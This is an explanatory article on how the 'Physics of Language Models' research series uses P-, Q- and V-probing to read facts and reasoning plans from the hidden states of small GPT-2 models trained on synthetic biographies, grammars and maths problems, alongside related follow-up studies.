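# Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's Use of Probing to Read Internal States in Physics of Language Models

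## What a probe is and how the series builds one

*Physics of Language Models* is a series of research papers, begun in 2023, on how language models handle grammar, store facts and solve maths problems. Part 1 covers grammar, Part 2 grade-school maths, Part 3 factual knowledge, and Part 4 model design. The lead author is Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who did most of the work at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. Yuanzhi Li of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI co-wrote Parts 1 to 3, and Tian Ye and Zicheng Xu joined for Part 2. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists four of the papers under the 2025 edition of ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. The abstract on the series' page at ICML, another such conference, describes the method as splitting "intelligence" into separate dimensions, creating synthetic data for each, and training models on it. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu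 (2025) compares such data to the frictionless planes and vacuum chambers of physics, which remove whatever would obscure the effect under study.

The series relies heavily on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal states. It uses them to study how a model does a task, because a test score shows only what the model can do.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

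The models in the series are transformers, the standard design for language models. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most of the papers use the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Simple words usually take one token, but the names of people and companies often take several. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) uses invented six-sentence biographies that average 73 tokens.

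The first stage of the network is the embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT2-small, the version the series uses most, a row has 768 numbers. The network looks up the row for each token of the text and passes these vectors through 12 layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Each layer outputs one vector of 768 numbers per token, called the token's hidden state at that layer, so a 73-token biography produces 73 × 12 = 876 hidden states. The model uses a token's hidden state from the last layer to predict the next token. Pretraining adjusts all the weights, over many passes through the text, until those predictions are good.

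In GPT-style models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state can depend only on those tokens and the model's weights. Suppose the text so far is just "Anya Briar Forger", the name of one of the invented people. If her employer can be read from the hidden state at that point, the information must come from the weights, because the text doesn't mention her employer.

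### Linear probes

Nobody can read an employer off 768 numbers by eye, so the experimenter trains a classifier to do it. Take a property with M possible values; in Part 3.1 there are 263 possible employers. A linear classifier keeps a list of 768 weights w and a constant b for each value. Given a hidden state h, it computes a score for each value j,

score(j) = w(j) · h + b(j),

and picks the value with the highest score. The experimenter trains the weights on examples with known answers while the language model itself stays frozen, meaning that training leaves its own weights untouched. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1, describe standard linear probing in these terms and add that the hidden layer is usually the last one.

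The probe is a weak classifier because a strong one, such as a large network, could compute the property itself, and its success might then reveal little about the model being probed. A weighted sum can compute very little, so when it succeeds, the property must already be present in the hidden states in a fairly simple form. Failure is harder to interpret, since the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

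Probing is older than the series. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 1, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) name Hewitt and Manning as forerunners. Hewitt and Manning used linear probes to compare the hidden states of BERT, an earlier Google model, with distances in the parse trees of sentences.

### Why invented text and small models

Many earlier studies probed models trained on internet data. Allen-Zhu and Li object in Part 3.1 that nobody knows what that data contained. A model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have extracted it from a biography, or its training data may have included a quiz page with the same question and answer. Deleting the question and retraining the model would not show which, because the data may also contain reworded, French or ungrammatical versions of it. Ye and colleagues face the same problem with GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school maths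 problems that may have leaked into the training data of existing models. GSM8K also has only about 7,500 training problems, too few to train a model from scratch.

Physics of Language Models uses programs to generate text and trains new models only on that text. For Part 3.1, a program generates 100,000 fictional people and assigns each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The model can learn where one of them, Anya Briar Forger, works only from this text. For the maths problems, Ye and colleagues reduce every solution to a template by removing its numbers and names. They sort the templates into 23 bins with a hash function (a fixed rule that spreads items evenly) and train on 17 of the bins. Test problems come from the other six, so no test problem shares a template with a training problem.

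Generated text helps with probing in two more ways. The program that wrote a text can also supply the right answer to every question about it, which gives the probe as many labelled examples as it needs. The experimenter can also change one feature of the text, such as the order of the sentences, train a second model and compare the two. Doing this with a commercial model would mean repeating a very expensive training run. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2026) estimates that a single synthetic run takes roughly 10 to 128 GPU-hours, compared with about 40,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of web text.

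The drawback is that a model trained only on invented biographies may not store facts the way a general-purpose model does.

### The common recipe

The series mainly uses three kinds of probe: P-probing and Q-probing for facts about people, and V-probing for maths problems. They are built in nearly the same way but differ in what text the model receives and where the classifier takes its input.

It starts with a pretrained model, which the authors freeze. They then allow one small change at the very bottom, in the embedding layer. The full embedding table E of GPT2-small has 50,256 rows (the count in Part 3.1) and 768 columns, or about 38.6 million numbers, and a probe that could alter all of them freely would have enormous room to manoeuvre. The authors add a low-rank update instead:

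E′ = E + AB,

where A has 50,256 rows and r columns, and B has r rows and 768 columns. The number r is the rank. With r = 2, each token gets just two numbers of its own, which set how far its vector moves along two directions that all tokens share. P-probing uses rank 2, V-probing rank 8, and Q-probing rank 16 on the main biography data.

The next component is a linear classifier, which takes the last-layer hidden state of one chosen token as input. Part 3.1 normalises the hidden states before this step to put them on a common scale. Each prediction task has its own classifier and embedding update, so a probe for employers and a probe for universities share only the frozen model.

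The last step is to train the added parts on some of the data and test them on the rest. In the experiments on people, Allen-Zhu and Li train the probes on half of the 100,000 people for 30,000 steps. They also use dropout in the frozen model, randomly setting some of its activations to zero, to keep the P-probes from overfitting.

Employers are independent of names in the invented data, so memorising the employers of the 50,000 people in the training half would not help the probe predict those of the 50,000 held out. The embedding update cannot supply the answer either, since changing the vector for "Anya" changes it for every Anya. If the probe does better than guessing on new people, it must be using the frozen model's weights or clues in the text so far.

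The answer to a maths problem follows from its text, so a probe might learn to compute some of the answer itself. Ye and colleagues therefore run the same probes on a transformer with random weights, and credit the pretrained model only where probes on it are significantly more accurate.

### Why "nearly linear"

Unlike a plain linear probe, the probes in this series change the input embeddings, because probing gives the model a task it was never trained on. Pretraining tunes the last hidden state to predict the next token. Just after "was born on", that token is part of a date, and predicting it doesn't particularly require the hidden state to make the person's employer easy to read. A slight change to the input can make the probed property easier to read from the frozen network.

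Some probes give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Q-probing uses a bare name, whereas the model was trained on 512-token sequences packed with whole biographies. V-probing appends the name of a quantity between special start and end markers, which need usable embeddings. Ye and colleagues call the embedding update arguably the minimum change needed for any non-trivial probing in their setting.

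The classifier on top is still linear, but the probe as a whole is not, because a change in the embeddings passes through all 12 nonlinear layers. This is why the probe is called "nearly linear". Strictly, the classifier reads the hidden states that the frozen network produces from a slightly altered input, rather than those the model would have produced by itself.

Allen-Zhu and Li tried P-probing with embedding updates of rank 4 as well as rank 2, and Q-probing with rank 64 as well as rank 16, and concluded that the smaller updates were sufficient. This is mildly reassuring, because a probe that relied mainly on its embedding update should improve with a larger one. Running the probes with no update would have been a more telling test, but they report no such run.

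### The size of one probe

Take a P-probe for employers on GPT2-small.

| Part | Calculation | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-2 embedding update | 2 × (50,256 + 768) | 102,048 |
| Classifier weights | 768 × 263 | 201,984 |
| Total | | 304,032 |

With a rank-2 update, the probe is about 0.25 per cent of the size of the model, which has 124 million parameters. The classifier's constants and the normalisation step add fewer than 2,000 numbers. A rank-16 update has 816,384 numbers, eight times as many as a rank-2 update, and brings the whole probe to a little over 1 million, or 0.8 per cent of the model.

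A probe is small compared with the model, but its 304,032 adjustable numbers give it easily enough capacity to memorise training examples about 50,000 people. Its accuracy on those examples would therefore prove very little.

### The first probe in the series: grammar

The series first used probes in Part 1, in a form closer to the textbook version. The data were strings from artificial context-free grammars. Each grammar is a set of rules for replacing one symbol with two or three others. In Part 1's main grammars, the replacements proceed level by level, from a single root symbol at level 1 to the final string at level 7, which is the only level the model is given. In one of these grammars, the final strings contain only the symbols 1, 2 and 3 and are typically a few hundred symbols long.

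These grammars are hard to parse because short stretches are ambiguous. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's examples, the hidden symbol 8 can turn into "1 2" and the hidden symbol 9 can turn into "1 2 1". A reader who has just seen "1 2" cannot tell whether an 8 has ended or a 9 is still in progress. Resolving the ambiguity generally requires the whole string and dynamic programming, which combines the solutions of smaller pieces.

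The probe asked whether a model trained only to predict the next visible symbol had nonetheless recovered the hidden ones. For each position in the string, it had to name the symbol above that position at every level, and to say whether a unit of that level ended there. It departed from the later recipe in two ways. It drew on the last-layer hidden states of all positions at once, where the later probes read a single token, and Part 1 describes no change to the embeddings. To predict the symbols above position i, the probe computed

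G(i) = Σ w(r, i, k) · f(r, h(k)), summed over all positions k and over 16 "heads" r,

where h(k) is the hidden state at position k and each f(r, ·) is a linear function. The weights w depend only on the positions i and k, never on the content of the string, so G is linear in the hidden states.

On the hardest of the main grammars, the probe named the hidden symbols with these accuracies, in per cent:

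| Level | GPT-2 variant, trained | Same design, random weights | DeBERTa, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the visible symbols) | 100 | 71.3 | 100 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 99.6 |
| 4 | 94.8 | 44.6 | 96.3 |
| 3 | 92.9 | 59.1 | 84.0 |
| 2 (just below the root) | 93.5 | 68.6 | 77.5 |

The GPT-2 variant in the table uses relative attention, which accounts for the distance between tokens. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, trains by filling in masked symbols, and the nearby symbols are often enough to do this. That would explain why DeBERTa does well at the lower levels of the tree and falls behind near the root.

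A probe's high accuracy on a trained model means little without a comparison to the same probe's accuracy on an untrained network. A network with random weights has learned no grammar, but a linear probe still gets 45 to 71 per cent of the symbols right from its hidden states. On an easier grammar, the probe reached 92.8 per cent at level 2 on the untrained network, compared with 100 per cent on the trained model.

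Allen-Zhu and Li then restricted the probe to the hidden state at a single position, or to that state and its immediate neighbours. The restricted probe still predicted the hidden symbol accurately at positions where a unit of the grammar ends. This result is stronger than the full probe's, because the full probe could use the entire string, including the part after the position being probed. The information is also where a dynamic-programming parser would need it. From this and the model's attention patterns, which tend to link the end of one unit to the end of an adjacent one, they concluded that the model works in a way resembling dynamic programming.

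Part 3.1 added P-probing and Q-probing later in 2023, and Part 2.1 added V-probing in 2024. In the newest papers, Allen-Zhu compared model designs mainly by their performance on synthetic tasks in 2025, and by benchmark and retrieval scores in 2026. The main findings of both papers rest on these measurements rather than on probes.

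## Where facts about a person are stored: P-probing and Q-probing

A language model can recite a text almost perfectly and still fail to answer simple questions about it. In Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT2-small on one biography for each of 100,000 invented people, for about 540 passes. After training, the model predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99 per cent accuracy. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked it the same questions about the other half. It answered 9.7 per cent correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy was 96.6 per cent.

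Both models had memorised the facts, so the difference had to be in how they stored them. P-probing and Q-probing are two ways to look for that difference.

### The biographies and the questions

Each person in the bioS dataset has five random attributes (birth date, birth city, university, major and employer) and a sixth, company city, which is the city where the employer has its headquarters. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, New Jersey. She studied Communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park, California. Her biography has one sentence per attribute, each built from one of roughly 50 templates. In the basic version, the attributes always come in the order listed above, and her name appears only in the first sentence.

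Knowledge augmentation means giving the same facts in several forms. Allen-Zhu and Li tried three kinds, separately and together: writing several biographies of each person in different words, shuffling the sentences, and replacing every pronoun with the person's full name.

Without augmentation, nothing they tried enabled the model to reliably answer questions about people left out of fine-tuning. A larger model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes over the biographies. Full fine-tuning produced nearly perfect answers about the people whose questions it included, but not about anyone else. Birth date was a partial exception, with 33 per cent accuracy, while the other five attributes averaged about 5 per cent. Birth date is also the only fact that always comes directly after the name.

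### P-probing: how early a fact becomes readable

P-probing, or position-based probing, measures how early in a biography each fact can be read from the model's hidden states. It uses six positions, each on the token just before an attribute. In Anya's biography, the first is the "on" in "was born on", and the fifth is the "at" before "Meta Platforms". At each position, probes with a rank-2 embedding update predict the attributes still to come. Six positions and six attributes allow up to 36 prediction tasks, but fixed-order biographies have only 21 because the probe does not predict facts already stated.

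For the model trained without augmentation, the probes predicted the first token of the employer and of the company city with these accuracies, in per cent:

| Position of the probe | Employer | Company city |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the birth date | about chance | 15.4 |
| Just before the birth city | 1.2 | 15.4 |
| Just before the university | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Just before the major | 2.4 | 13.0 |
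| Just before the employer | 99.5 | 69.1 |
| Just before the company city | – | 100 |
| Always guessing the commonest value | 1.5 | 14.8 |

At the first position, the model has already processed Anya's full name, but the probe predicts her employer no better than chance. Its accuracy stays there through three more sentences, then becomes nearly perfect at the point where the model has to write the employer. When the training data instead contains five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe predicts the employer at the first position with 99.9 per cent accuracy.

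Probe accuracy for the company city is at chance at the first four positions, then jumps to 69.1 per cent one sentence before the city appears. The model is about to write the employer there, and the employer determines the city. The city therefore becomes readable when the employer does, even though the person's name has been in the text from the start. Accuracy probably falls short of 100 per cent because the hidden state is tuned to produce the employer's first token, and a linear classifier has to extract the city from that state.

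Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the unaugmented model has learned a "flawed logic", in which each fact depends on the facts before it. Its rule would be something like "born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". The rule works for reciting, because the same facts always come first. A question about Anya gives only her name, so the model has no earlier facts to apply the rule to.

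P-probing shows when a fact becomes readable, but not what the model derived it from. The employer column would look much the same if the model looked up Anya's employer from her name, but only after reading "She had a professional role at". The model's failure on questions counts against this explanation, since a question also supplies the name and the kind of fact wanted.

Comparing datasets helps more. The table gives first-position accuracy for two attributes, along with accuracy on questions about the people left out of fine-tuning:

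| Biographies per person | Employer | Birth city | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | about chance | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| One, shuffled | 21.4 | 19.2 | 4.4 |
| Five, reworded, fixed order | 5.5 | 44.6 | 41 |
| Five, same sentences reshuffled | 97.0 | 58.0 | 70 |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 99.9 | 100 | 96.6 |

In the second row, the probes improve while the answers get worse. Each attribute comes first in one of six shuffled biographies on average, and the probe, placed right before it, can then read it easily. That alone gives about 17 per cent accuracy, so with a single shuffled biography the model links very little of the information to the name. Shuffling also means that birth date no longer always follows the name. First-position accuracy for birth month drops from 100 to 26.1 per cent, which would account for much of the fall in correct answers.

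Company city gives the best evidence that a model can store one fact as dependent on another. When each person has five reworded biographies, with the sentences in a fixed order and the full name in every sentence, the probe reads the employer at the first position 98.1 per cent of the time but the company city only 58.8 per cent. The employer always comes before the city in these texts, so the model can get the city from the employer without linking it directly to the person. When the sentences are shuffled, the city often comes first, and the model can't rely on the employer to predict it. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe reads the city at the first position 99.8 per cent of the time.

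Allen-Zhu and Li tested this dependence with another dataset, bioS couple, which groups the six sentences into three fixed pairs and shuffles only the order of the pairs. Birth date always comes just before birth city, university before major, and employer before company city. The probe's accuracy on the second fact of a pair depended heavily on whether the first had already appeared, and more varied biographies weakened this effect without removing it. One weakness of the design is that the birth city always comes right after the birth date, and a fact is easy to read just before it appears, whether or not it depends on an earlier one. The probe's low accuracy earlier in the text, when the model has seen the name but not the first fact of the pair, is stronger evidence of dependence.

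### Q-probing: the name alone

A P-probe always reads the model in the middle of a biography, so its result depends on the surrounding text. Some of the knowledge might be stored in phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance" rather than in the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also noticed that birth dates could become easier to read after words like "was born on", and even the first position comes after such a phrase. This may partly explain why the P-probe reads the birth month perfectly in the unaugmented model, while the fine-tuned model gives the full date only a third of the time.

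Q-probing, or query-based probing, replaces the biography with just the person's full name between a starting token and an ending token. The probe, with its rank-16 embedding update, reads the hidden state at the ending token. Separate probes predict an attribute's first token and its whole value. Q-probing leaves out full birth dates because there are 67,200 possible dates and only 50,000 people to train the probe on.

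Across the differently augmented versions of bioS, accuracy on questions closely followed Q-probing accuracy. Fine-tuning could teach the model to answer questions about an attribute when a linear probe could predict that attribute from the person's name, but not otherwise. The pattern also held for bioR, a second set of biographies that Meta's Llama model wrote in a looser, more natural style. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a fact is extractable to the degree that pretraining has linked it directly to the person's name. Without that link, they say, fine-tuning may be unable to make the fact extractable, whatever the prompts or settings.

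### Celebrities

Real training data covers some people far better than others. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original 100,000 people, now the "minority", still had one shuffled biography each. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the minority rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although the text about them had not changed. With the Llama-written biographies, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent.

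Both probes showed that the minority's facts had become more closely tied to their names. P-probes could read the facts earlier in the biography, and Q-probes could read more of them from the name alone. The model had apparently learned from the celebrity biographies to store facts with people's names, and did so for everyone. The benefit was fairly specific to the format of the biographies. It shrank when the minority biographies kept a fixed sentence order and the celebrity ones did not, and the model still did poorly on the questions when Wikipedia and books were added instead of celebrities.

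Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer a partial explanation. They trained small models on similar biographies and found that learning stalls before the models pick up facts about individuals. During the stall, the models develop the attention patterns that connect a name to its facts. The stall is shorter if some people appear much more often than others, and the models can then use the patterns learned from those people for everyone else.

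### BERT-style models

To test whether the dependence on sentence order is specific to models that process text from left to right, Allen-Zhu and Li built a version of GPT-2 in which every token can attend to every other. They trained it like BERT, to restore words hidden at random, and gave it nearly twice as many training steps. It did well on birth dates and majors but struggled with the other attributes, even with augmentation. Q-probing accuracy again matched its accuracy on questions.

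Their explanation is that a hidden word is easiest to guess from the visible word most closely related to it. If "Bellevue" is hidden and "WA" is visible, the state is a better clue than the person's name, so the model links the city to the state. The month, day and year of a birth date reveal nothing about one another, and many majors are single words, so the model has to use the name to guess these.

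The result does not extend to all models trained to fill gaps. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on biographies of 100 invented people, without any paraphrases. It scored 89.2 per cent on questions about them. The masking may explain the difference. BERT-style training selects about 15 per cent of words, so the nearby word that helps predict a hidden one is usually visible, whereas LLaDA's training varies the share and often hides most of the text. LLaDA had also already trained on a large body of general text, and the scoring was more lenient, giving credit for each correct word.

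### The advice, and later tests in larger models

Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to rewrite important but rare texts several times before pretraining. A small model such as Llama-7B can do this because rewriting requires no knowledge of the facts, and they suggest having it shuffle the sentences too. Even translating the biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40 per cent.

They also recommend including question-and-answer data in pretraining instead of saving it for fine-tuning. When they mixed questions about half the people into pretraining on single biographies, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half. But questions made up 80 per cent of that training mix, far more than in ordinary pretraining. Rewriting is easier to adopt, and *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition (2025)* describes the repeated rephrasing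 of knowledge-dense text as a real-world practice.

Rewording also helps larger models. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same 100 biographies. It scored 12.1 per cent without paraphrases and 96.2 per cent with five per person. Those paraphrases kept the sentences in order, and the small bioS model reached only 41 per cent with paraphrases of that kind. A model already trained on a great deal of text may need less variety, though the lenient scoring makes the two figures hard to compare.

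The evidence that facts are stored at the name is more mixed. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on fixed-order biographies of 10,000 invented people. They trained linear classifiers on the models' final hidden states. The classifiers did much worse with the name alone than with the name plus the phrase that introduces the fact, such as "was involved in work as". However, they lacked the embedding update that helps a Q-probe extract a particular attribute, so the gap does not show that the name lacks the information.

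The same experiment supports the "flawed logic". When the Llama model was trained on biographies first and questions afterwards, the name plus phrase gave only 47.8 per cent of the accuracy on a person's occupation that the full preceding text gave. When biographies and questions were mixed together in training, the Llama model's figure was 81.6 per cent. So the model trained in two stages relied on the earlier sentences.

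Earlier work on real language models suggests how both the name and the phrase can matter. In Zucchet and colleagues' summary of that work, attention first gathers the parts of a name at its last token, and feed-forward layers then add the facts the model has stored about that person. A later attention layer picks out the fact needed to complete the sentence. On this account, the facts are already present at the name, and the phrase determines which one is selected.

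Mehri and Schütze (2026) ran the closest test in larger models, in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took 70 relations that the models had already learned, such as the continent a place belongs to, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". After fine-tuning a model to link Paris with "crab", they checked whether it also linked Munich with "crab", even though the rule was never stated. They tested 11 open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters.

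Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer at the last token of the name. Within each model, relations that were easier to read also generalised better, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. The model's ability to state the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. This fits the finding from bioS that a model can recall a fact without being able to build on it. However, the study is correlational and did not test whether changing how readable a relation was would change generalisation.

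Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) intervened on models' hidden states in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They first fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on new biomedical and academic facts until the models recalled at least 97 per cent of them. On questions that chained two of these facts together, accuracy was between 5 and 18 per cent. They then copied the hidden state of the entity in the question from one layer to another, adding no new information. In Qwen-2.5-3B, this raised accuracy on the biomedical chains from 11.4 to 54.2 per cent. They used the correct answers to pick the most effective layers, so the higher figure is an upper bound, but the model had clearly stored facts that it could not use. The obstacle here was the layer at which the information appeared, which probes of the last layer alone would not reveal.

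Stored but unreachable facts also turn up in commercial models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' answers. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they had to answer without reasoning first. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of facts from little-read pages and could directly recall 63.3 per cent of those. For popular pages, it had stored 99.5 per cent and could directly recall 84.6 per cent of those. We would expect this gap from the bioS results if popular facts appear on the web in more varied forms, though the study did not measure variety. Rewording the questions made no significant difference,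 so these models, unlike the small bioS model, were not tied to particular wordings.

Training after pretraining, or reasoning before answering, can recover more facts than the bioS experiments suggest. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. *Beyond Reasoning (2026)* reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, can make the model reliably recall facts it rarely produced before. The method requires the model to produce the right answer occasionally, so it would have few recalled answers to reinforce in the unaugmented bioS model, where most correct answers about employers may be lucky guesses.

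## What a model has worked out before it writes: V-probing

P-probing and Q-probing are used to find facts that a model memorised during training. The answer to a new maths problem isn't in the model's weights, so the model has to work it out from the text. Suppose a problem gives X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the model has to find Y. The shortest solution computes X = 5 and then Y = 7, without computing E.

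Ye and colleagues give this example in Part 2.1. They trained GPT2-small on problems of this kind, and it almost never computes an unnecessary quantity like E. Yet it writes its solutions from left to right, with no rough work to sort useful quantities from useless ones. Its hidden states should therefore already distinguish X from E in some way before it writes the first step. V-probing, or variable probing, tests whether they do.

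### The iGSM problems

The synthetic dataset, iGSM, imitates the GSM8K benchmark. For each problem, a program draws a dependency graph of quantities, which Ye and colleagues call parameters. An arrow runs from each parameter to every parameter computed from it. In the example, arrows run from X to E and from X to Y. A parameter is necessary if it is the parameter in the question or if a path of arrows leads from it to that parameter.

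The program then describes the graph in stilted English sentences, such as "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17", and shuffles them. Some parameters, such as the total number of backpacks in a school, have no sentence of their own, so the model has to compute them from other parameters by adding and multiplying.

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 = 7. Every value is between 0 and 22, so a small model can memorise the whole multiplication table. A wrong answer therefore points to faulty reasoning rather than faulty arithmetic. According to the paper's 2025 conference edition, its conclusions would also hold with 2003 in place of 23.

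The training solutions list only the necessary parameters, each one after everything it depends on. The number of arithmetic operations in the solution sets the difficulty. Models for the medium set train on problems with up to 15 operations and are tested on problems with up to 23. For the hard set, the limits are 21 and 32. Each set has two versions, one with the question after the problem and one with the question before it.

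Ye and colleagues count a solution as correct only if every step is right. The model trained on medium problems with the question placed last solved 99.1 per cent of problems with 15 operations, 91.8 per cent with 20 and 76.8 per cent with 23. Its correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary parameters. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, retrained the model with the same recipe and got 98.3, 77.0 and 39.7 per cent. The result for lengths seen in training was therefore replicated, but performance on longer problems varies considerably between training runs.

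### How V-probing works

The experimenter cuts the text off at a chosen point and appends a start marker, the name of a parameter and an end marker. As usual in the series, the probe uses a rank-8 embedding update and a linear classifier, which here predicts some property of the named parameter from the hidden state at the end marker. Because the name is part of the input, one V-probe can handle all of the roughly 100,000 possible parameter names. P-probing would be impractical here because it needs a separate classifier for each attribute.

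The six tasks differ in the property probed and in where the text stops. A and B stand for any two parameters, and the last column uses the three-variable example.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Where the text stops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| nece(A) | Whether A is necessary for the answer | After the problem and question | True for X, false for E |
| dep(A, B) | Whether A depends on B, directly or through other parameters | After the problem, before any question that follows it | True for E on X, false for Y on E |
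| known(A) | Whether the solution has already computed A | Before the solution or after any of its sentences | After the first step, true for X only |
| value(A) | The value of A, or "not yet computed" | Same | After the first step, 5 for X |
| can_next(A) | Whether A is ready to compute in the next sentence | Same | After the first step, true for E and Y |
| nece_next(A) | Whether A is both ready and necessary | Same | After the first step, true for Y only |

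A V-probe has few trainable parameters but is trained for a long time. On the medium problems, Ye and colleagues trained each probe for 100,000 steps, as many as in pretraining, with half as many examples per step. With that much training, the comparison with a randomly initialised model is essential. They report high accuracy on all six tasks compared with the random model, except on the longest problems, where the pretrained model's own solutions also become less reliable.

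### What the probes found

These results appear only in the full paper. The ICLR 2025 proceedings contain an extended abstract that stops at the finding about short solutions, although the conference reviewed the full paper.

For medium problems with the question last, the probes had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | Always answering "false" | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
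| nece | – | 98.7 | 94.7 |
| can_next | – | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| nece_next | 92 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| nece_next, true cases only | 0 | 96.5 | 93.4 |
| dep, true cases only | 0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| dep, false cases only | 100 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Most pairs of parameters don't depend on each other, so a probe that always answered "false" would score 83 per cent on dep. It would score 92 per cent on nece_next. An overall accuracy of 99 per cent is therefore less impressive than it looks. Accuracy on the true cases is a better test, and the probes do well on those too.

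The nece task has the opposite imbalance. Puduppully and colleagues found that half of the problems with 20 operations state no unnecessary parameter, so a probe that labelled every parameter necessary would also do well. Resampled questions are a harder test. They keep the text of a problem but ask about a different parameter, which usually leaves more of the text irrelevant. On problems that originally had 15 operations, resampling lowers nece accuracy from 99.8 to 93.4 per cent, but only from 99.9 to 98.5 per cent when the question comes first.

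Ye and colleagues conclude that the model plans ahead and has identified all the necessary parameters by the end of the question. During the solution, it also keeps track of what it has computed and what it could compute next.

Another experiment shows, without probes, that a model can calculate silently. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model of the same size to give only the final answer. It solved every test problem with up to four operations and 58.2 per cent of those with ten. At 15 operations it solved 24.7 per cent, not far above the roughly 15 per cent it could get by always answering zero. A 12-layer model can evidently do several steps of a problem internally, but only a limited number.

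### Facts in the text and facts in the weights

The same kind of model fails at much simpler silent reasoning when the facts come from memory. In Part 3.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took a model that could state the birth date of nearly everyone in its training biographies. They fine-tuned it to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, without writing the month first. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, it answered correctly for 75.9 per cent of people outside the fine-tuning set, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Learning to sort 12 months into two groups should take only a few dozen examples.

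The model did worse on other comparisons. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100 university majors an arbitrary rank and asked the model which of two people had studied the higher-ranked major. After it was trained on data about 50,000 people, it answered correctly 53.9 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50.5. When it wrote down both majors first, it was correct 99.6 per cent of the time. The 2025 edition of the paper reports similar failures in commercial models up to Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0, which are now several generations old.

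Ye and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the facts are. In iGSM, everything the model needs is in the text, whereas in Part 3.2 it has to retrieve a fact from its weights and then operate on it. One possible reason is that retrieval finishes in the later layers, leaving too few layers for the next step. An experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which moving a hidden state to another layer made stored facts usable, supports this explanation. However, the models' training also differed, since the iGSM model practised its task throughout pretraining, while the biography model learned its task only in fine-tuning.

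### What the probes reveal about mistakes

Ye and colleagues used resampled questions to study unnecessary steps, because the model takes hardly any on ordinary questions. On problems that originally had 15 operations, with the question last, the model's correct solutions included 332 unnecessary parameters. The nece probe classified 93.4 per cent of all parameters in these problems correctly, but only 105 of the 332 (31.6 per cent). It had classified the other 227 as necessary before the model began its solution.

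Someone using the probe could therefore have predicted most of these detours. The share varies with the problems. The probe correctly classified 49.2 per cent of the needless parameters on the medium set with 21 operations, and about 17 to 24 per cent on the hard set. The overall figure of 93.4 per cent is an imperfect comparison because it includes parameters that were necessary. A better comparison would be the probe's accuracy on needless parameters that the model left out.

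Puduppully and colleagues offer a reason for the detours. The iGSM program first builds a chain of necessary parameters ending at the one in the question, then adds the irrelevant ones. During training, the question always asks for the end of that chain. When the researchers asked about a different parameter, 89 to 97 per cent of the needless parameters the model computed were on the original chain, although only 18 to 28 per cent of the needless parameters available were on it. The model seems to have partly learned to work towards the end of that chain.

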